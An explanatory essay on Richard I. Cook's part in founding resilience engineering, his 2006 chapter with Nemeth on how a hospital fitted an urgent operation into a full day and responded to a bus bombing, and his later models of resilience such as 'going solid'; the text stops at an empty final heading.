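# Richard I. Cook, the founding of resilience engineering, and "Taking Things in One's Stride"

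## Cook's part in the start of resilience engineering

Richard I. Cook (1953–2022) was an anesthesiologist and safety researcher who studied how hospitals and other hazardous workplaces fail and how the people in them usually prevent failure. In October 2004 he attended the meeting in Söderköping, Sweden, where resilience engineering began as a field. Resilience engineering is the study and design of systems that can cope with demands nobody planned for. Cook and fellow researcher Christopher Nemeth wrote a chapter called "Taking things in one's stride" for the field's first book (2006). The chapter describes how hospital staff fit an urgent operation into a full surgical day and how a hospital responded to the suicide bombing of a bus.

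### Accidents and human error

Resilience engineering grew out of dissatisfaction with the usual way of explaining accidents. Cook worked for over three decades with David Woods, who studied human factors at Ohio State University. In *Operating at the Sharp End* (1994), they cited surveys that attributed between 70% and 82% of anesthetic incidents to the human element. Surveys in aviation attributed more than 70% to the crew. Industries that saw people as the unreliable part of a system tried to leave less to them by turning to standard practices, work rules and automation.

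Cook and Woods thought these percentages were much better evidence of how reviewers judge than of why systems fail. To call something a human error, a reviewer has to believe that the performance just before the incident was clearly flawed and that it led directly to the outcome. Reviewers seldom make these judgments unless something has gone wrong or nearly has, so they know the outcome, which the people they are judging did not know at the time.

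Psychologists call the resulting distortion hindsight bias. Woods and Cook (1999) describe the typical experiment in *The New Look at Error, Safety, and Failure*. Two groups of judges assess the same behavior, but the experimenters tell one group that the episode ended badly and the other that it ended well or neutrally. The first group consistently finds more fault, even when the experimenters warn the judges beforehand that knowing the outcome may sway them.

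Some errors are nonetheless real. One of the 1994 cases concerns an elderly patient with diabetes and heart disease who needed emergency surgery to remove a clot from an arm artery. The anesthetist treated a blood pressure of about 200/100, and after a second drug the systolic pressure fell to 90 within ten minutes. The patient survived, but tests later showed a heart attack had occurred at some point between arrival in the emergency room and the end of surgery. Anesthesiologists who reviewed the case believed that their colleague had mistaken low fluid volume for high. But the physicians who saw the patient first had also missed the low volume, and a diuretic given in the emergency room had contributed to it. "Human error" is a fair label for part of this case, but it omits most of what someone would need to know to prevent another.

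Cook and Woods described the missing part with a pair of terms from the psychologist James Reason. People at the sharp end, such as nurses, anesthesiologists and pilots, do the hazardous work directly. Managers, regulators, designers and insurers are at the blunt end, where they set the resources and constraints of that work. An anesthetist may face pressure to cut costs and keep patients moving while having to avoid any harm to the patient, and much of that pressure comes from people who never enter the operating room. Cook (1999) summarized these ideas on one page in *A brief look at the New Look in complex system failure*, which shows the usual response to accidents as a cycle. An organization blames and retrains its staff and adds rules and technology. These additions make the system more complex, which leads to new kinds of failure.

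### From software to the operating room

Most of what follows comes from Adaptive Capacity Labs' *The Career, Accomplishments, and Impact of Richard I. Cook*, a tribute that Woods and two other colleagues wrote after Cook's death. After graduating in 1975, Cook worked as a software engineer at Control Data Corporation. He decided on medical school in 1980, partly because it seemed that computers would someday support clinical work. He earned his medical degree in 1986 and a year later joined the anesthesiology department at Ohio State to study how physicians perform, and how they deal with computers, during incidents in the operating room.

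Cook began working with Woods's team in 1988. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation paid for them to study what expertise in anesthesia consists of and how it protects patients. Woods's laboratory also gave Cook access to aviation, space operations and semiconductor manufacturing. In 1994 he finished his residency and moved to the University of Chicago, where he founded the Cognitive Technologies Laboratory two years later.

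This mixture of skills was useful in 1992, when a computerized infusion device kept delivering a drug while it was apparently switched off. The anesthesia team acted fast enough that the drug went into a garbage can instead of the patient. Over the next 48 hours Cook built an apparatus to show what the device was doing internally, and the investigation uncovered many design problems. Cook considered the team's quick action as much a part of the event as the equipment fault, whereas an ordinary incident report might have recorded only the fault and that no harm was done.

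Between 1998 and 2000 he turned such observations into a general argument. In *How Complex Systems Fail*, Cook (1998) held that complex systems have many more opportunities for failure than accidents, and that practitioners usually block the failures that get past the designed defenses. In their 1999 primer, Woods and Cook wrote that "people actively create safety" by resolving conflicts between goals, anticipating hazards, working around obstacles, recovering from misunderstandings and closing gaps between plans and real situations.

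In 2000, the *British Medical Journal* published an article by Cook, Marta Render and Woods called "Gaps in the continuity of care and progress on patient safety". A gap is a break in a patient's care, such as a change of shift or a transfer between wards, where information or attention can get lost. Practitioners spend much of their effort noticing and bridging these gaps. Rules meant to make hospitals safer by restricting what practitioners may do can therefore also stop them from bridging gaps that the rule-makers never knew about. The US Veterans Health Administration funded a "Gaps Center" that same year, with Cook as co-director.

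### The Söderköping meeting

Woods and Erik Hollnagel, then professor of human-machine interaction at Linköping University, made the proposal that brought researchers to Sweden. They held that resilience could be built into systems of people and technology, and that the growing complexity and interdependence of those systems made this necessary. Fourteen senior researchers took part in the discussion, which Abrahamsson (2013), in *Proceedings of the fourth Resilience Engineering Symposium*, dates to 25–29 October 2004. Sweden's civil aviation authority and nuclear power inspectorate sponsored the meeting, according to Evans (2006) in *Resilience Engineering*, a review for a group at the Royal Aeronautical Society.

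The proposal opposed safety work driven by hindsight. Woods and Hollnagel open the book's prologue by complaining that this approach has dominated both research and practice. Companies act on accidents that have already happened to them or to others in their industry. Woods and Hollnagel find the motive natural in a company but more surprising in a researcher.

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker wrote up the discussion for the book. By his account, the group wanted organizations to get smarter at reporting the next adverse event, so that they could better manage how they make decisions about controlling risk. It also wanted them to detect drift into failure before a breakdown. Drift is a gradual slide towards danger in which each step looks normal at the time. Large accidents had shown that what an organization counts as normal is highly negotiable, and nobody had a working model that could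 reveal drift while it was under way. Dekker called his chapter a chronicle of "the emergence of confused consensus", which suggests that the participants agreed on what was wrong with safety work sooner than on what resilience was.

### The 2006 book and Cook's three chapters

The book that followed was Hollnagel, Woods and Leveson's *Resilience Engineering Concepts and Precepts*. According to its publisher's description, the central claim is that failure results from the adaptations people must make to cope with a complex world, and is not a breakdown or malfunction. People have limited time and resources, so their adjustments are always approximate. On this view, good and bad outcomes come from the same kind of work, and a researcher who studies only accidents sees a small and unrepresentative part of it.

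Evans counts 21 papers in *Resilience Engineering* (2006), leaving out several pieces by Yushi Fujita that appear between the main papers. The book has three parts, with seven papers on concepts, nine on practical cases and five on organizing for safety. Cook co-wrote three of them, which are sixth, thirteenth and twentieth in this count. He wrote the thirteenth, "Taking things in one's stride", with Nemeth, and it is among the practical cases. He wrote the other two with Woods.

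The earlier of these is Woods and Cook's *Incidents – Markers of Resilience or Brittleness?*. A brittle system stops working after even a slight disturbance. Researchers usually judge how well a system adapts by watching it respond to disruptions, but Woods and Cook point out that these incidents are ambiguous. If a nurse catches a wrong drug just before a patient gets it, the catch is evidence that the ward can absorb trouble, but the near miss is also evidence that the ward was close to its limit. Woods and Cook want investigators to use disruptions to find those limits and learn how the system behaves near them, so that an organization can notice its capacity to adapt shrinking and step in. Counting incidents is not enough for this, because a system that is coping comfortably can have the same count as one that is about to stop coping.

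"Distancing through differencing", the twentieth paper, describes how people fail to learn from accidents elsewhere because they look for differences between themselves and those involved and conclude that the accident holds no lesson for them. Cook and Woods had come close to this point in their 1999 primer, where they proposed a simple test of an organization's safety culture, which was to see whether, after a failure, everyone proposes changes for other groups to make. They found it curious that people believe their own good intentions protect them from processes that lead others into failure.

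Readers received the book warmly, with some reservations about how new it was. Reason called it the most thought-provoking collection he had read in a very long time. A reviewer for the newsletter of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society thought its contributions very important but hesitated to share Woods's view that they amounted to a paradigm shift. Both remarks appear on the publisher's page, where one expects praise, so the hesitation probably deserves more weight than the compliments. Evans, reading for people in aviation, found that the book did not really articulate a solution. He credited it with bringing together academic ideas that had emerged independently and were generally consistent, and he liked its emphasis on helping people recover from errors as well as preventing them.

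Some contributors to the book raised a sharper objection. Bergström, van Winsen and Henriqson (2015), in *On the rationale of resilience in the domain of safety*, quote them as saying that safety is about preventing accidents, so resilience in the everyday sense of surviving them was of no interest. The contributors also asked whether the field already had terms for staying out of danger under difficult conditions, if "resilience" was meant to cover that too. They had in mind "high reliability organisations", the name researchers in the 1980s and 1990s gave to organizations that run hazardous operations with very few accidents. Later critics repeated the complaint. It has some force against Cook's early work too, because he borrowed the phrase "high reliability" in the 1999 primer to describe teams that spot trouble before it does harm.

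### Was Cook a founder?

Calling Cook a "founder" claims too much if it means that the field was his idea. The tribute gives the fullest account of his role, and a generous one, but it credits Woods and Hollnagel with the proposal and says that Cook joined the group discussing it. Woods had good reason to give Cook as much credit as the facts allowed, since he was Cook's research partner for 33 years and helped him start a company. The company's own profile, Adaptive Capacity Labs' *Richard Cook*, calls him a "pioneer". Bergström and colleagues describe the field's origin at Söderköping as a "somewhat collective conception", which is consistent with counting Cook as one of fourteen founding participants.

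It is unclear whether Nemeth attended the meeting in Söderköping. The book has at least 25 authors, well over the number of senior researchers at the meeting, so contributing a chapter does not prove attendance.

The tribute also says that Cook's work around 2000 anticipated the field, and two texts from 1999 support this without relying on his friends' memories. The June 1999 version of his one-page summary already lists "resilience", along with vulnerabilities, hazards and expertise, among the things an investigation should learn about. That September, he and Woods warned that organizations under pressure may use the benefits of a change to raise productivity instead of to build "a more resilient, robust and therefore safer system". Both texts use the term only in passing, and because Woods co-wrote the second, it doesn't show which of them introduced it.

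Cook kept revising the summary. By 2015 it had "resilience" in the title and a sentence saying that practitioners' work in bridging gaps results in "systemic resilience". His claim would be stronger if he had written that sentence before the Söderköping meeting. Citations of a version dated 8 September 2004, almost seven weeks before the meeting, give the title with "resilience", but this is weak evidence that the version also contained the sentence. Woods and Hollnagel had presumably been planning the meeting for some time by early September, so Cook could have taken the word from them.

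Cook's importance to resilience engineering is better shown by his work on the idea than by the history of the word "resilience". By 2000 he had argued in print that safety in hospitals depends on what practitioners do to bridge gaps, and had spent more than a decade watching them do it. Few people could have brought both a clinician's experience and that much fieldwork to a discussion of how systems adapt. His professional society, HFES, remembered him mainly for other work. Its *In Memoriam Richard I Cook* lists "How Complex Systems Fail" and the book *Behind Human Error* among his most notable contributions.

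## The two hospital cases and how the chapter explains them

The chapter, subtitled "Cognitive features of two resilient performances", uses a description of each performance as its evidence. Cook and Nemeth write as "practitioner researchers", meaning people who engage directly with sharp-end work and with those who do it. Cook belonged to the anesthesia department of the university where he ran his laboratory, which received over $2 million in competitive outside funding over 15 years, according to Adaptive Capacity Labs. An anesthesiologist watching a colleague manage the day's operations can tell which decisions are hard, which a visiting researcher might miss.

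The details of both cases given here come from *Resilience and Resilience Engineering in Health Care* (2014), a later article that Cook wrote with Fairbanks, Wears, Woods and others. It names no hospital, city or date for either case, and it doesn't say who observed the events. Fairbanks and colleagues recommend emergency departments for "process tracing", in which investigators follow people's movements and communications through an episode, because work there is mostly short-term and can be followed from start to finish. The two cases could have come from this kind of observation, from interviews or from a participant's memory, and how far a reader can trust the small details depends on which.

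### Fitting in a soft emergency

Partway through a busy day, a hospital's operating room staff learn that they have to add an emergency operation to the schedule. The anesthesiologist "running" the operating rooms coordinates the response.

The anesthesiologist starts by asking about the patient. Fairbanks and colleagues put "soft" and "emergency" in quotation marks, presumably because calling a case an emergency doesn't establish how long the patient can wait. Surgeons may use the same word for someone bleeding heavily and for someone who will be safe until the evening. The anesthesiologist has to know enough medicine to work out from the diagnosis how much time there is.

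The anesthesiologist next surveys the operating rooms to see which are in use and when they are likely to be free. The anesthesiologist also has to know how fast the patient can get there from the emergency department, because a room that stands empty until the patient arrives is wasted. Then the anesthesiologist negotiates over who gets which resources, because other people already have plans for them. The emergency operation is added to the schedule without much effect on the rest of it. Fairbanks and colleagues add that this took several assessments, which makes sense, because an operation that runs late can spoil a plan that looked good half an hour earlier.

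In *Automatic Updating of Times Remaining in Surgical Cases Using Bayesian Analysis*, Dexter, Epstein and colleagues (2009) point out that the status boards in operating rooms usually show scheduled end times, which are poor predictions of when a room will be free. If surgeons have been working for an hour and a half on an operation planned for two hours, the median time remaining is more than half an hour, because the operation can no longer be one of those that finished within an hour and a half.

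An example with invented numbers shows how these pieces of knowledge work together. It is 1:00 p.m. and the operating rooms close at 5:00. The emergency operation will take 90 minutes, and the patient can be in a room 30 minutes from now. Staff need 30 minutes to clean a room between operations.

- In Room A, surgeons began a two-hour operation at 11:30. A one-hour operation comes next.
- In Room B, an operation will end at 2:30, and nothing follows it.
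- Room C is clean, and a three-hour operation that needs equipment fixed in that room is about to start.

Room A's operation is scheduled on the board to end at 1:30. Suppose the last ten operations of this type took 60, 75, 85, 105, 120, 120, 135, 150, 180 and 210 minutes. The median is 120 minutes, which matches the schedule. But three of the ten ended within 90 minutes, and this one is still going after 90. The median of the other seven is 135 minutes, so 1:45 is a better guess for the end, and Room A should be clean at 2:15.

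| Plan | Emergency operation starts | Delay to planned operation | Work after 5:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use Room C now | 1:30 | 2 h 30 min | 1 h 30 min |
| Use Room A and keep its next patient there | 2:15 | 2 h | 15 min |
| Use Room A and move its next patient to Room B | 2:15 | 45 min | None |
| Wait for Room B | 3:00 | None | None |

If the patient can safely wait until the evening, waiting for Room B is the best plan because it disturbs nobody. If the operation has to start by 2:00, Room C is the only safe choice and the hospital must accept a long evening. An anesthesiologist who trusted the board would expect Room A to be ready exactly at 2:00 and might choose it, and the operation would then probably start 15 minutes too late.

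If the deadline is 2:30, the anesthesiologist can use Room A and move its next patient to Room B. This is far less disruptive than making that patient wait for Room A, but the staff in Room B have to take on an operation they weren't expecting, the surgeon has to agree to change rooms, and Room B has to be free that afternoon.

Fairbanks and colleagues call such alternatives degrees of freedom, meaning the different ways to use people, rooms, equipment and time when a disturbance comes. The response to the soft emergency used several of them. In the example, a manager who had filled Room B's afternoon to raise productivity would have removed the two least disruptive plans, and nobody would have noticed the loss until an emergency arrived.

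Adjustments like this are probably common. In group interviews for *Managing complexity in the operating room*, nurses, nurse anesthetists and surgeons said they create safe care partly by preparing for expected and unexpected events, and by adapting when the unexpected happens.

### Responding to the bus bombing

The other case begins with a suicide bombing of a bus in a city. It caused more than 50 casualties, whom rescuers took to hospitals. Fairbanks and colleagues don't say how many reached the hospital in the case.

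Staff from around the hospital went to the emergency department before the casualties arrived. Fairbanks and colleagues call this "self-mobilization", which suggests that people went without waiting for orders. Some took on roles outside their normal jobs.

The staff had good reason to gather early. Casualties from a bus bombing arrive within minutes of one another, so the hospital has little time to add staff as the need becomes clear. After a building collapse or a railroad accident, by contrast, many of the injured are trapped, so they reach the hospital in a slow but steady flow.

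Senior clinicians worked in the triage area, where staff sort patients by urgency, and treated patients there. This let the hospital make decisions at once using its best clinical judgment. Portable imaging and laboratory equipment gave results almost immediately. Staff then sent casualties to different places for care, which presumably kept the triage area clear for new arrivals. *The Israeli experience*, a review from a Jerusalem hospital that dealt with many such attacks, describes a similar practice of sending intensive care staff to the emergency room.

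Meanwhile the staff dropped most of their routine paperwork. This saved time when it was most needed, but staff later had to establish who some of the patients were, trace where each had gone in the hospital, and complete the missing records. The gaps could also affect care, since a blood test is of little use if nobody is sure whose blood it was. The staff accepted a later risk to some patients so that they could treat all of them faster.

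Normal operations resumed within a few hours. Fairbanks and colleagues say that the casualties received efficient treatment, but they give no death rates or waiting times to check this against. They attribute the smooth response partly to practice, because the hospital had dealt with similar events over the previous two years. The staff therefore knew a good deal about what a bombing would be like, though not when the next one would come.

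### Knowledge, goals and sudden demands

Cook and Nemeth explain both performances the same way. As Son, Peres and Sasangohar summarize it in *Conceptualizing Multiagency Emergency Management System as Joint Cognitive System*, resilient performance comes from the interaction of distributed cognition, the relations between goals and means, and sudden demands.

Distributed cognition is thinking that a group does together. Cook and Nemeth had been studying it in operating rooms, which may be how they came across the soft emergency. In a 2004 paper from the Chicago laboratory, Nemeth, Cook and colleagues defined it as a shared awareness of goals, plans and details that no one person fully grasps. Part of this awareness is in physical objects, and for operating rooms they listed a sheet showing who is available, a master schedule, a graph of the rooms and a display board. In *Discovering healthcare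 cognition* (2006), Nemeth, O'Connor and Klock used such objects to study how staff cope with complicated clinical work.

In the soft emergency, the anesthesiologist has to combine what is on the board with what surgeons and nurses know about their own patients. The bombing left much less time to consult anyone, and the shared awareness probably came mostly from experience. People who had been through earlier attacks would know where to go and what others were likely to do.

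The relations between goals and means matter because most goals in a hospital serve other goals. A nurse fills in a form so that colleagues can identify a patient, and they identify the patient to give the right treatment. When a sudden demand threatens a high-level goal, people can give up a lower one to protect it. *Minding the Gaps* (Nemeth, Wears, Cook and colleagues, 2008) calls this a sacrifice decision. The 2014 article gives further examples, such as a doctor using a more toxic antibiotic on a critically ill patient, or a department giving a procedure to less competent staff so that its best people can do something more important.

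A sacrifice in this sense is deliberate, and making a good one takes knowledge. Staff who skip paperwork because they are tired save the same few minutes, but the staff who responded to the bombing knew what they needed the time for and kept some of the records. Fairbanks and colleagues do not say which records they kept, though that would help anyone planning for a similar event.

Cook and Nemeth also assume what they call a "many-to-many mapping" in human performance in complex systems. Such a mapping links each item in one group to several in another, and vice versa. Son and colleagues use the same phrase for a scheme of their own, which they do not credit to Cook and Nemeth. In a one-to-one scheme, each type of disturbance has one planned response, and the organization fails when it meets a disturbance it has no plan for. In the many-to-many scheme, each disturbance creates several needs,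 and each response can meet some of them. The organization fails only if it is left with a need that no available response can meet. For instance, an emergency service with no plan for a shortage of hospital beds might put patients in hotel rooms.

The scheme fits the bombing well. The hospital needed quick decisions, extra staff and space for treatment, and bringing senior clinicians to triage helped with the first two. But people can combine responses only if those responses exist, which depends on how others have set up the system.

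Fairbanks and colleagues describe a failure of the automated drug dispensers in an emergency department. A patient with severely narrowed airways needed an inhaler immediately, and the nurses found an unused one among medicines waiting to go back into the machine. For more than 45 minutes, staff then sent runners to the pharmacy with handwritten orders and gave up the usual accounting for drugs to get them quickly. The staff were resourceful, but they were also lucky to find the inhaler, because the emergency carts held drugs for treating a cardiac arrest, while the drug that could prevent one in this patient was normally available only from the dispenser. The hospital later changed the setup so that staff could get into the locked device if it failed again.

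According to Fairbanks and colleagues, resilience requires both alternatives and people who can assess the situation and direct resources to the most important goals. This is more informative than just listing knowledge, goals and demands, which are present in almost any hospital emergency, including those that go badly.

Nemeth and colleagues describe an emergency department whose staff lost the ability to assess their situation. At 3:00 one afternoon the department was already holding 43 patients waiting for beds elsewhere in the hospital. A critically ill patient arrived during the change of shift, and five more followed over the next four hours. The staff ran out of stretchers and put new patients in chairs. They later called the episode "free fall", because they no longer knew how many patients they had or what was wrong with them. They could deal only with life-threatening illness,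 and did not feel in control again until about 10:00 p.m. As far as Nemeth and colleagues know, no patient was harmed as a result.

The free fall supports the chapter's emphasis on shared knowledge. The staff were still working hard and had some alternatives, but without a clear picture of their patients, they had to make a much larger sacrifice and give up care for everyone who was not in immediate danger. But this is only one case, and the department was also short of space and equipment, so lost knowledge was not the only problem.

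### How the two cases differ

Fairbanks and colleagues call the soft emergency "very small" and the bombing "large", and use the two cases to argue that resilience exists at different scales. One anesthesiologist coordinated the response to the soft emergency, and probably few people had to change their plans. The response to the bombing involved the entire hospital, and much of it depended on people acting without central direction.

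The sacrifices differed too. Fairbanks and colleagues say that staff gave up some goals in all their cases, but they never say what anyone gave up in the soft emergency. Most likely, another operation started late. That would be a small loss, which makes the soft emergency weaker evidence for the idea of sacrifice than the bombing, where staff clearly gave something up and had to deal with the consequences.

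The bombing was much more demanding, but the need to reorganize was easier to recognize. Nemeth and colleagues observe that hospitals are reluctant to reorganize completely unless an outside event makes the need obvious. After a bombing, nobody has to argue for dropping the paperwork. When patients accumulate over an afternoon, as they did in the free fall, no single arrival makes it clear that normal work has to stop. In the soft emergency, the label "emergency" is also unreliable, so the anesthesiologist has to find out how much disruption the case justifies.

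The return to normal after the bombing was also quick partly because the casualties came almost all at once and then stopped coming. Nemeth and colleagues distinguish between a large influx of patients, which a department can meet by borrowing staff and then recover from rapidly, and an extended one. In an extended influx, people work longer or double shifts, and the department may need days to recover. If the same number of patients had arrived over several days, a hospital with the same staff and experience might have taken much longer to recover.

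## What Cook meant by resilience

In *Taking Things in One's Stride*, Cook and Nemeth define resilience as "a feature of some systems" that lets them respond to sudden, unanticipated demands for performance and then return to normal quickly, with as little loss of performance as possible.

### The 2006 definition, clause by clause

Cook meant resilience as a feature of systems, not toughness of character. The Kipling lines about keeping your head while others lose theirs can obscure this, as can the chapter's title, because both sound like praise for calm people. But even a calm anesthesiologist can't do much when every room is full and there is nobody to call. In *Resilience and Resilience Engineering in Health Care*, Fairbanks, Cook and their colleagues write that the flexible part of a system at the moment of disturbance is mostly its sharp-end workers. What those workers can do depends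 on how the system is set up.

The word "some" matters too, because brittle systems lack this feature. Fairbanks and colleagues give the example of the 2010 "flash crash", when US share prices plunged within minutes.

"Demands for performance" are demands for extra or different work. Neither hospital case involves damage to the hospital, so resilience here differs from the everyday sense of recovery from injury. "Unanticipated" fits the cases less well, because operating rooms get emergencies all the time and the hospital in the bombing case had dealt with similar attacks before. If the word meant that nobody had imagined such an event, it would exclude both examples, so Cook and Nemeth probably meant something closer to "unscheduled".

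The last part of the definition allows performance to drop. Suppose patients with minor injuries normally wait 30 minutes in two emergency departments, and a bus crash sends 20 casualties to each. In Department A, the wait rises to an hour and is back to 30 minutes by the evening. In Department B, it rises to three hours and is still long the next morning. Department A is more resilient by this definition because its performance dropped less and recovered sooner.

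This comparison is easy because it uses a single measure. After the bombing, staff let record-keeping get much worse so that they could treat patients faster, and the definition gives no way to judge whether that was a good trade-off. Cook (2015) later filled this gap in *Second stories*, a talk for the air traffic organization Eurocontrol. He described a resilient system as one that can react when something disturbs it, redirect its work towards "higher level goals" and then go back to normal. The hospital staff made this shift when they sacrificed paperwork for faster treatment.

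### Safety records and success

A good safety record is not the same as resilience, either. Nemeth and colleagues write that resilience does not depend on counts of adverse events or estimates of their probability. One reason is that accidents in safe industries are too rare to be informative. In the Eurocontrol talk, Cook described organizations as constantly experimenting with more efficient ways to work, and asked how many such experiments it would take to produce an accident if the accident rate were one in a million.

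An organization that carries out 10,000 operations a year at that rate has a 99% chance of a year without accidents. If its experiments make each operation ten times as dangerous, the chance is still about 90%, and the organization will more likely than not go five years without an accident. Its managers could easily conclude that the changes were harmless.

At a 2013 workshop, summarized in the National Academies' *Ideas to Innovation*, Cook described what he called a deep paradox. Accidents are rare because of resilience, but their rarity can convince people that there are no hazards. The things that prevent accidents then look like inefficiencies, and managers remove them.

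Success can mislead in the same way, since a system may succeed through luck or because nothing difficult happened. Fairbanks and colleagues look instead at whether people change how they work as demands change, make deliberate trade-offs between goals, and persist as the pressure grows. They accept that a resilient system may fail in a severe disturbance and that a system without resilience may not fail at all. This is reasonable, but it means nobody can identify a resilient system from its results alone.

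### Going solid

Cook had a model of how hospitals lose resilience before the chapter came out. Cook and Rasmussen (2005), in *Going solid*, adapted it from one that Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, had published in 1997. They picture the state of a hospital as a point on a map, which they call the operating point. Three boundaries surround it:

- Beyond the boundary of economic failure, the hospital goes out of business.
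- Beyond the boundary of unacceptable workload, the staff are too exhausted to function.
- Beyond the boundary of unacceptable performance, there is an accident.

Managers push the operating point away from economic failure and workers push it away from overload, and together these pressures move it towards accidents. Nobody knows exactly where the accident boundary is until an accident happens, so organizations use rules, policies and customs to set a "marginal boundary" some distance inside it. Cook (2015), in *A brief look at Going Solid and the Dynamics of Safety*, calls crossing the marginal boundary an incident.

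When staff cross this boundary several times without harm, they may decide that it was too cautious and move it outwards, although the accident boundary has not moved. New rules, safety campaigns and the memory of a recent accident push the operating point back. But Cook argued in the Eurocontrol talk that their effects fade, while the economic and workload pressures are permanent.

The risk of an accident depends on how close the operating point is to the accident boundary and on how far it can suddenly move. A hospital can work near the boundary for a long time if its operating point makes only small movements. "Going solid", a slang term from nuclear power, makes those movements large. A steam boiler is manageable while it contains both steam and water, because steam compresses and cushions changes in pressure. If the boiler fills completely with water, its behavior changes suddenly and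 it becomes hazardous and hard to control.

In a hospital, free beds serve the same purpose as the steam. When the intensive care unit is full, staff can usually keep a new patient in the recovery room or the emergency department for a while. Cook and Rasmussen describe a large American hospital where this was no longer possible. Patient A's operation was nearly over, but the recovery room had no space. Patient B was in the recovery room because there was no intensive care bed. Patient C was well enough to leave intensive care but needed a ward bed. Patient D was in that bed, ready to go home but waiting for a relative to collect him, so a delay by the relative could hold up the operating room.

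The hospital stayed like this for about five weeks. Nurses and administrators paired each new surgical patient with a patient they expected to leave, and senior managers got involved in decisions about individual beds. In another case, starting surgery before a bed was free had become routine. A surgical team cancelled an operation after the patient was under anesthesia, because a patient the team had counted on moving out of intensive care got worse.

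Staff also began to hide capacity. A unit might report that a bed was being cleaned, or keep a recovered patient in intensive care to hold the bed for another patient's operation. This made sense for each unit, but it prolonged the shortage for the whole hospital.

Cook and Rasmussen conclude that a hospital that has "gone solid" is brittle, because small events such as a late discharge have large effects. On this model, a hospital can lose its resilience within weeks without changing its staff or rules, although the 2006 phrase "a feature of some systems" makes resilience sound permanent.

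The model is only a description, however. It has no units, and Cook and Rasmussen acknowledged that there was little or no work on locating a real system's operating point. Their cases show convincingly how one delay causes another. They believe going solid also makes accidents more likely, but they give no accident rates from before and after a system goes solid.

### Spare capacity that looks like waste

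In Cook's account, managers at the blunt end tend to see spare capacity, the distance between the operating point and the marginal boundary, as money the organization could save, while practitioners at the sharp end tend to see it as safety. An empty intensive care bed does cost money every day and may be needed only occasionally. Going solid can even improve a hospital's finances, because it spreads the fixed costs over more patients.

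Nemeth and colleagues compare this to a coal-fired power plant that doesn't pay for the damage its acid rain causes. A hospital that cuts its reserves records a saving at once, but the harm comes later, in a crisis, when people may not connect it with the cut. In both of the chapter's cases, staff drew on reserves such as slack in the surgical schedule and senior clinicians who could leave their other work. The same staff in a solid hospital would have had far fewer options, however skilled they were.

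Some reserves also take a long time to rebuild. Fairbanks and colleagues note that a new medical or nursing school may take many years to mature, and that workers build up expertise over years or decades. Places with few surprises are especially likely to give up these reserves, because nobody there has recently seen them needed.

An unused resource isn't necessarily valuable. Fairbanks and colleagues concede that resilience may be expensive and that hospitals have to decide how much to invest in it under uncertainty. The definition doesn't help a manager distinguish a useful reserve from a waste of money.

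### Later definitions

Cook co-authored two later papers that define resilience more broadly. The 2008 paper by Nemeth and colleagues contains two definitions. The one in the body is close to the 2006 wording but adds that a system may "even continue" normal operations instead of having to resume them. The one in the abstract is quite different because it covers adjustments before a disturbance as well as during and after it. The 2014 article by Fairbanks and colleagues extends the abstract's wording to opportunities and expected conditions.

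| Definition | What the system faces | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Cook and Nemeth, 2006 | Sudden, unanticipated demands | Responds, then returns to normal quickly with little loss |
| Nemeth and colleagues, 2008 (abstract) | Changes, disturbances and continuous stress | Adjusts before, during or after them to sustain required operations |
| Fairbanks and colleagues, 2014 | Changes, disturbances and opportunities, in expected and unexpected conditions | Adjusts before, during or after them to sustain required operations |
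| Cook, 2015 | A disturbance | Responds, shifts performance towards higher goals, then returns to "normal" |

The broader wording probably came from Hollnagel, who co-wrote both papers. His chapter *The four cornerstones of resilience engineering* (2009) defines a resilient system as one that can adjust "prior to, during, or following changes and disturbances", almost the same wording as the 2008 abstract. The 2008 paper has five authors and the 2014 article has six, so neither is good evidence that Cook had changed his mind. When Cook gave a definition on his own in 2015, he again described resilience as responding and returning to normal, though he put "normal" in quotation marks.

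The 2014 article also states that resilience is present before the disturbance. This is a smaller change than it seems, because whatever lets a system respond must already exist when the demand arrives. But it shifts attention from the drama of the response to the rooms, supplies, training and authority that people arrange on ordinary days.

### Is this only "rebound"?

Hollnagel describes resilience as four abilities. A resilient system can respond to events, monitor its own condition and its surroundings, anticipate what may happen, and learn from failures and successes. He told the National Academies workshop that these abilities depend on each other, and that the output of one is often the input to another.

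The 2006 definition mentions only responding, but the two cases also include monitoring, anticipating and learning. The anesthesiologist monitored the operating rooms and predicted when they would be free. Staff gathered in the emergency department because they anticipated casualties, and they worked smoothly partly because they had learned from earlier attacks. The definition leaves out most of what Cook and Nemeth thought made these performances possible.

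Woods sorted the field's usage differently. Woods (2015), in *Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future of resilience engineering*, distinguished four meanings of the word, which a hospital can illustrate:

- **Rebound** is recovery from a trauma and return to equilibrium, as when a flooded hospital reopens.
- **Robustness** is the ability to absorb more kinds of disruption, as when a hospital installs backup generators.
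- **Graceful extensibility** is the ability to stretch when a surprise goes beyond the system's usual limits, as when staff turn a lobby into a ward.
- **Sustained adaptability** is the ability to keep adapting to new surprises as conditions change, as when a hospital reorganizes repeatedly over decades.

In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2016), Woods treats graceful extensibility as the opposite of brittleness, which he describes as a rapid collapse of performance when events push a system past its limits. He worries especially about "saturation", when current demands have used up a system's ability to respond to new ones. This is much the same condition as going solid, and Woods cites a study by Cook of intensive care staff as an example of people trying to control saturation.

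Woods also says that the 2006 book used "resilience" for something other than rebound or robustness, which oversimplifies Cook and Nemeth's definition. Their definition requires a return to normal, which is essentially rebound, but it also covers how a system performs while the demand lasts. A hospital that turned away every casualty and reopened promptly the next morning would have rebounded without responding to the demand. The definition is best read as rebound plus a requirement to perform under pressure. It doesn't specify whether the system meets that requirement with ordinary reserves or by stretching beyond its usual limits.

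The soft emergency needed skill, but the staff probably handled it within the normal range of operating room work. The response to the bombing went further. People took on new roles, moved senior clinicians to triage and changed which goals came first, which closely matches what Woods means by graceful extensibility. The cases provide less evidence of sustained adaptability. The hospital improved over two years of similar attacks, but this doesn't show how it would have adapted to a different kind of threat.

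In another chapter of the same book, Woods and Cook describe resilience as how well a system adapts and to what range of variation, without mentioning a return to normal, so the definition Cook wrote with Nemeth was probably never his whole view. He also seems to have distrusted definitions, since he titled a talk at the field's second symposium, in November 2006, "A very simple resilience definition? (No!) Model? (No!) Example!"

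Nemeth and colleagues cite that talk when they discuss how health care responds to rising demand. One of their examples is an emergency department that continually has too many patients, which might open an extra observation room and hire staff for it. Here the department adapts by changing permanently, and going back to the old normal would be a mistake.

### Bone

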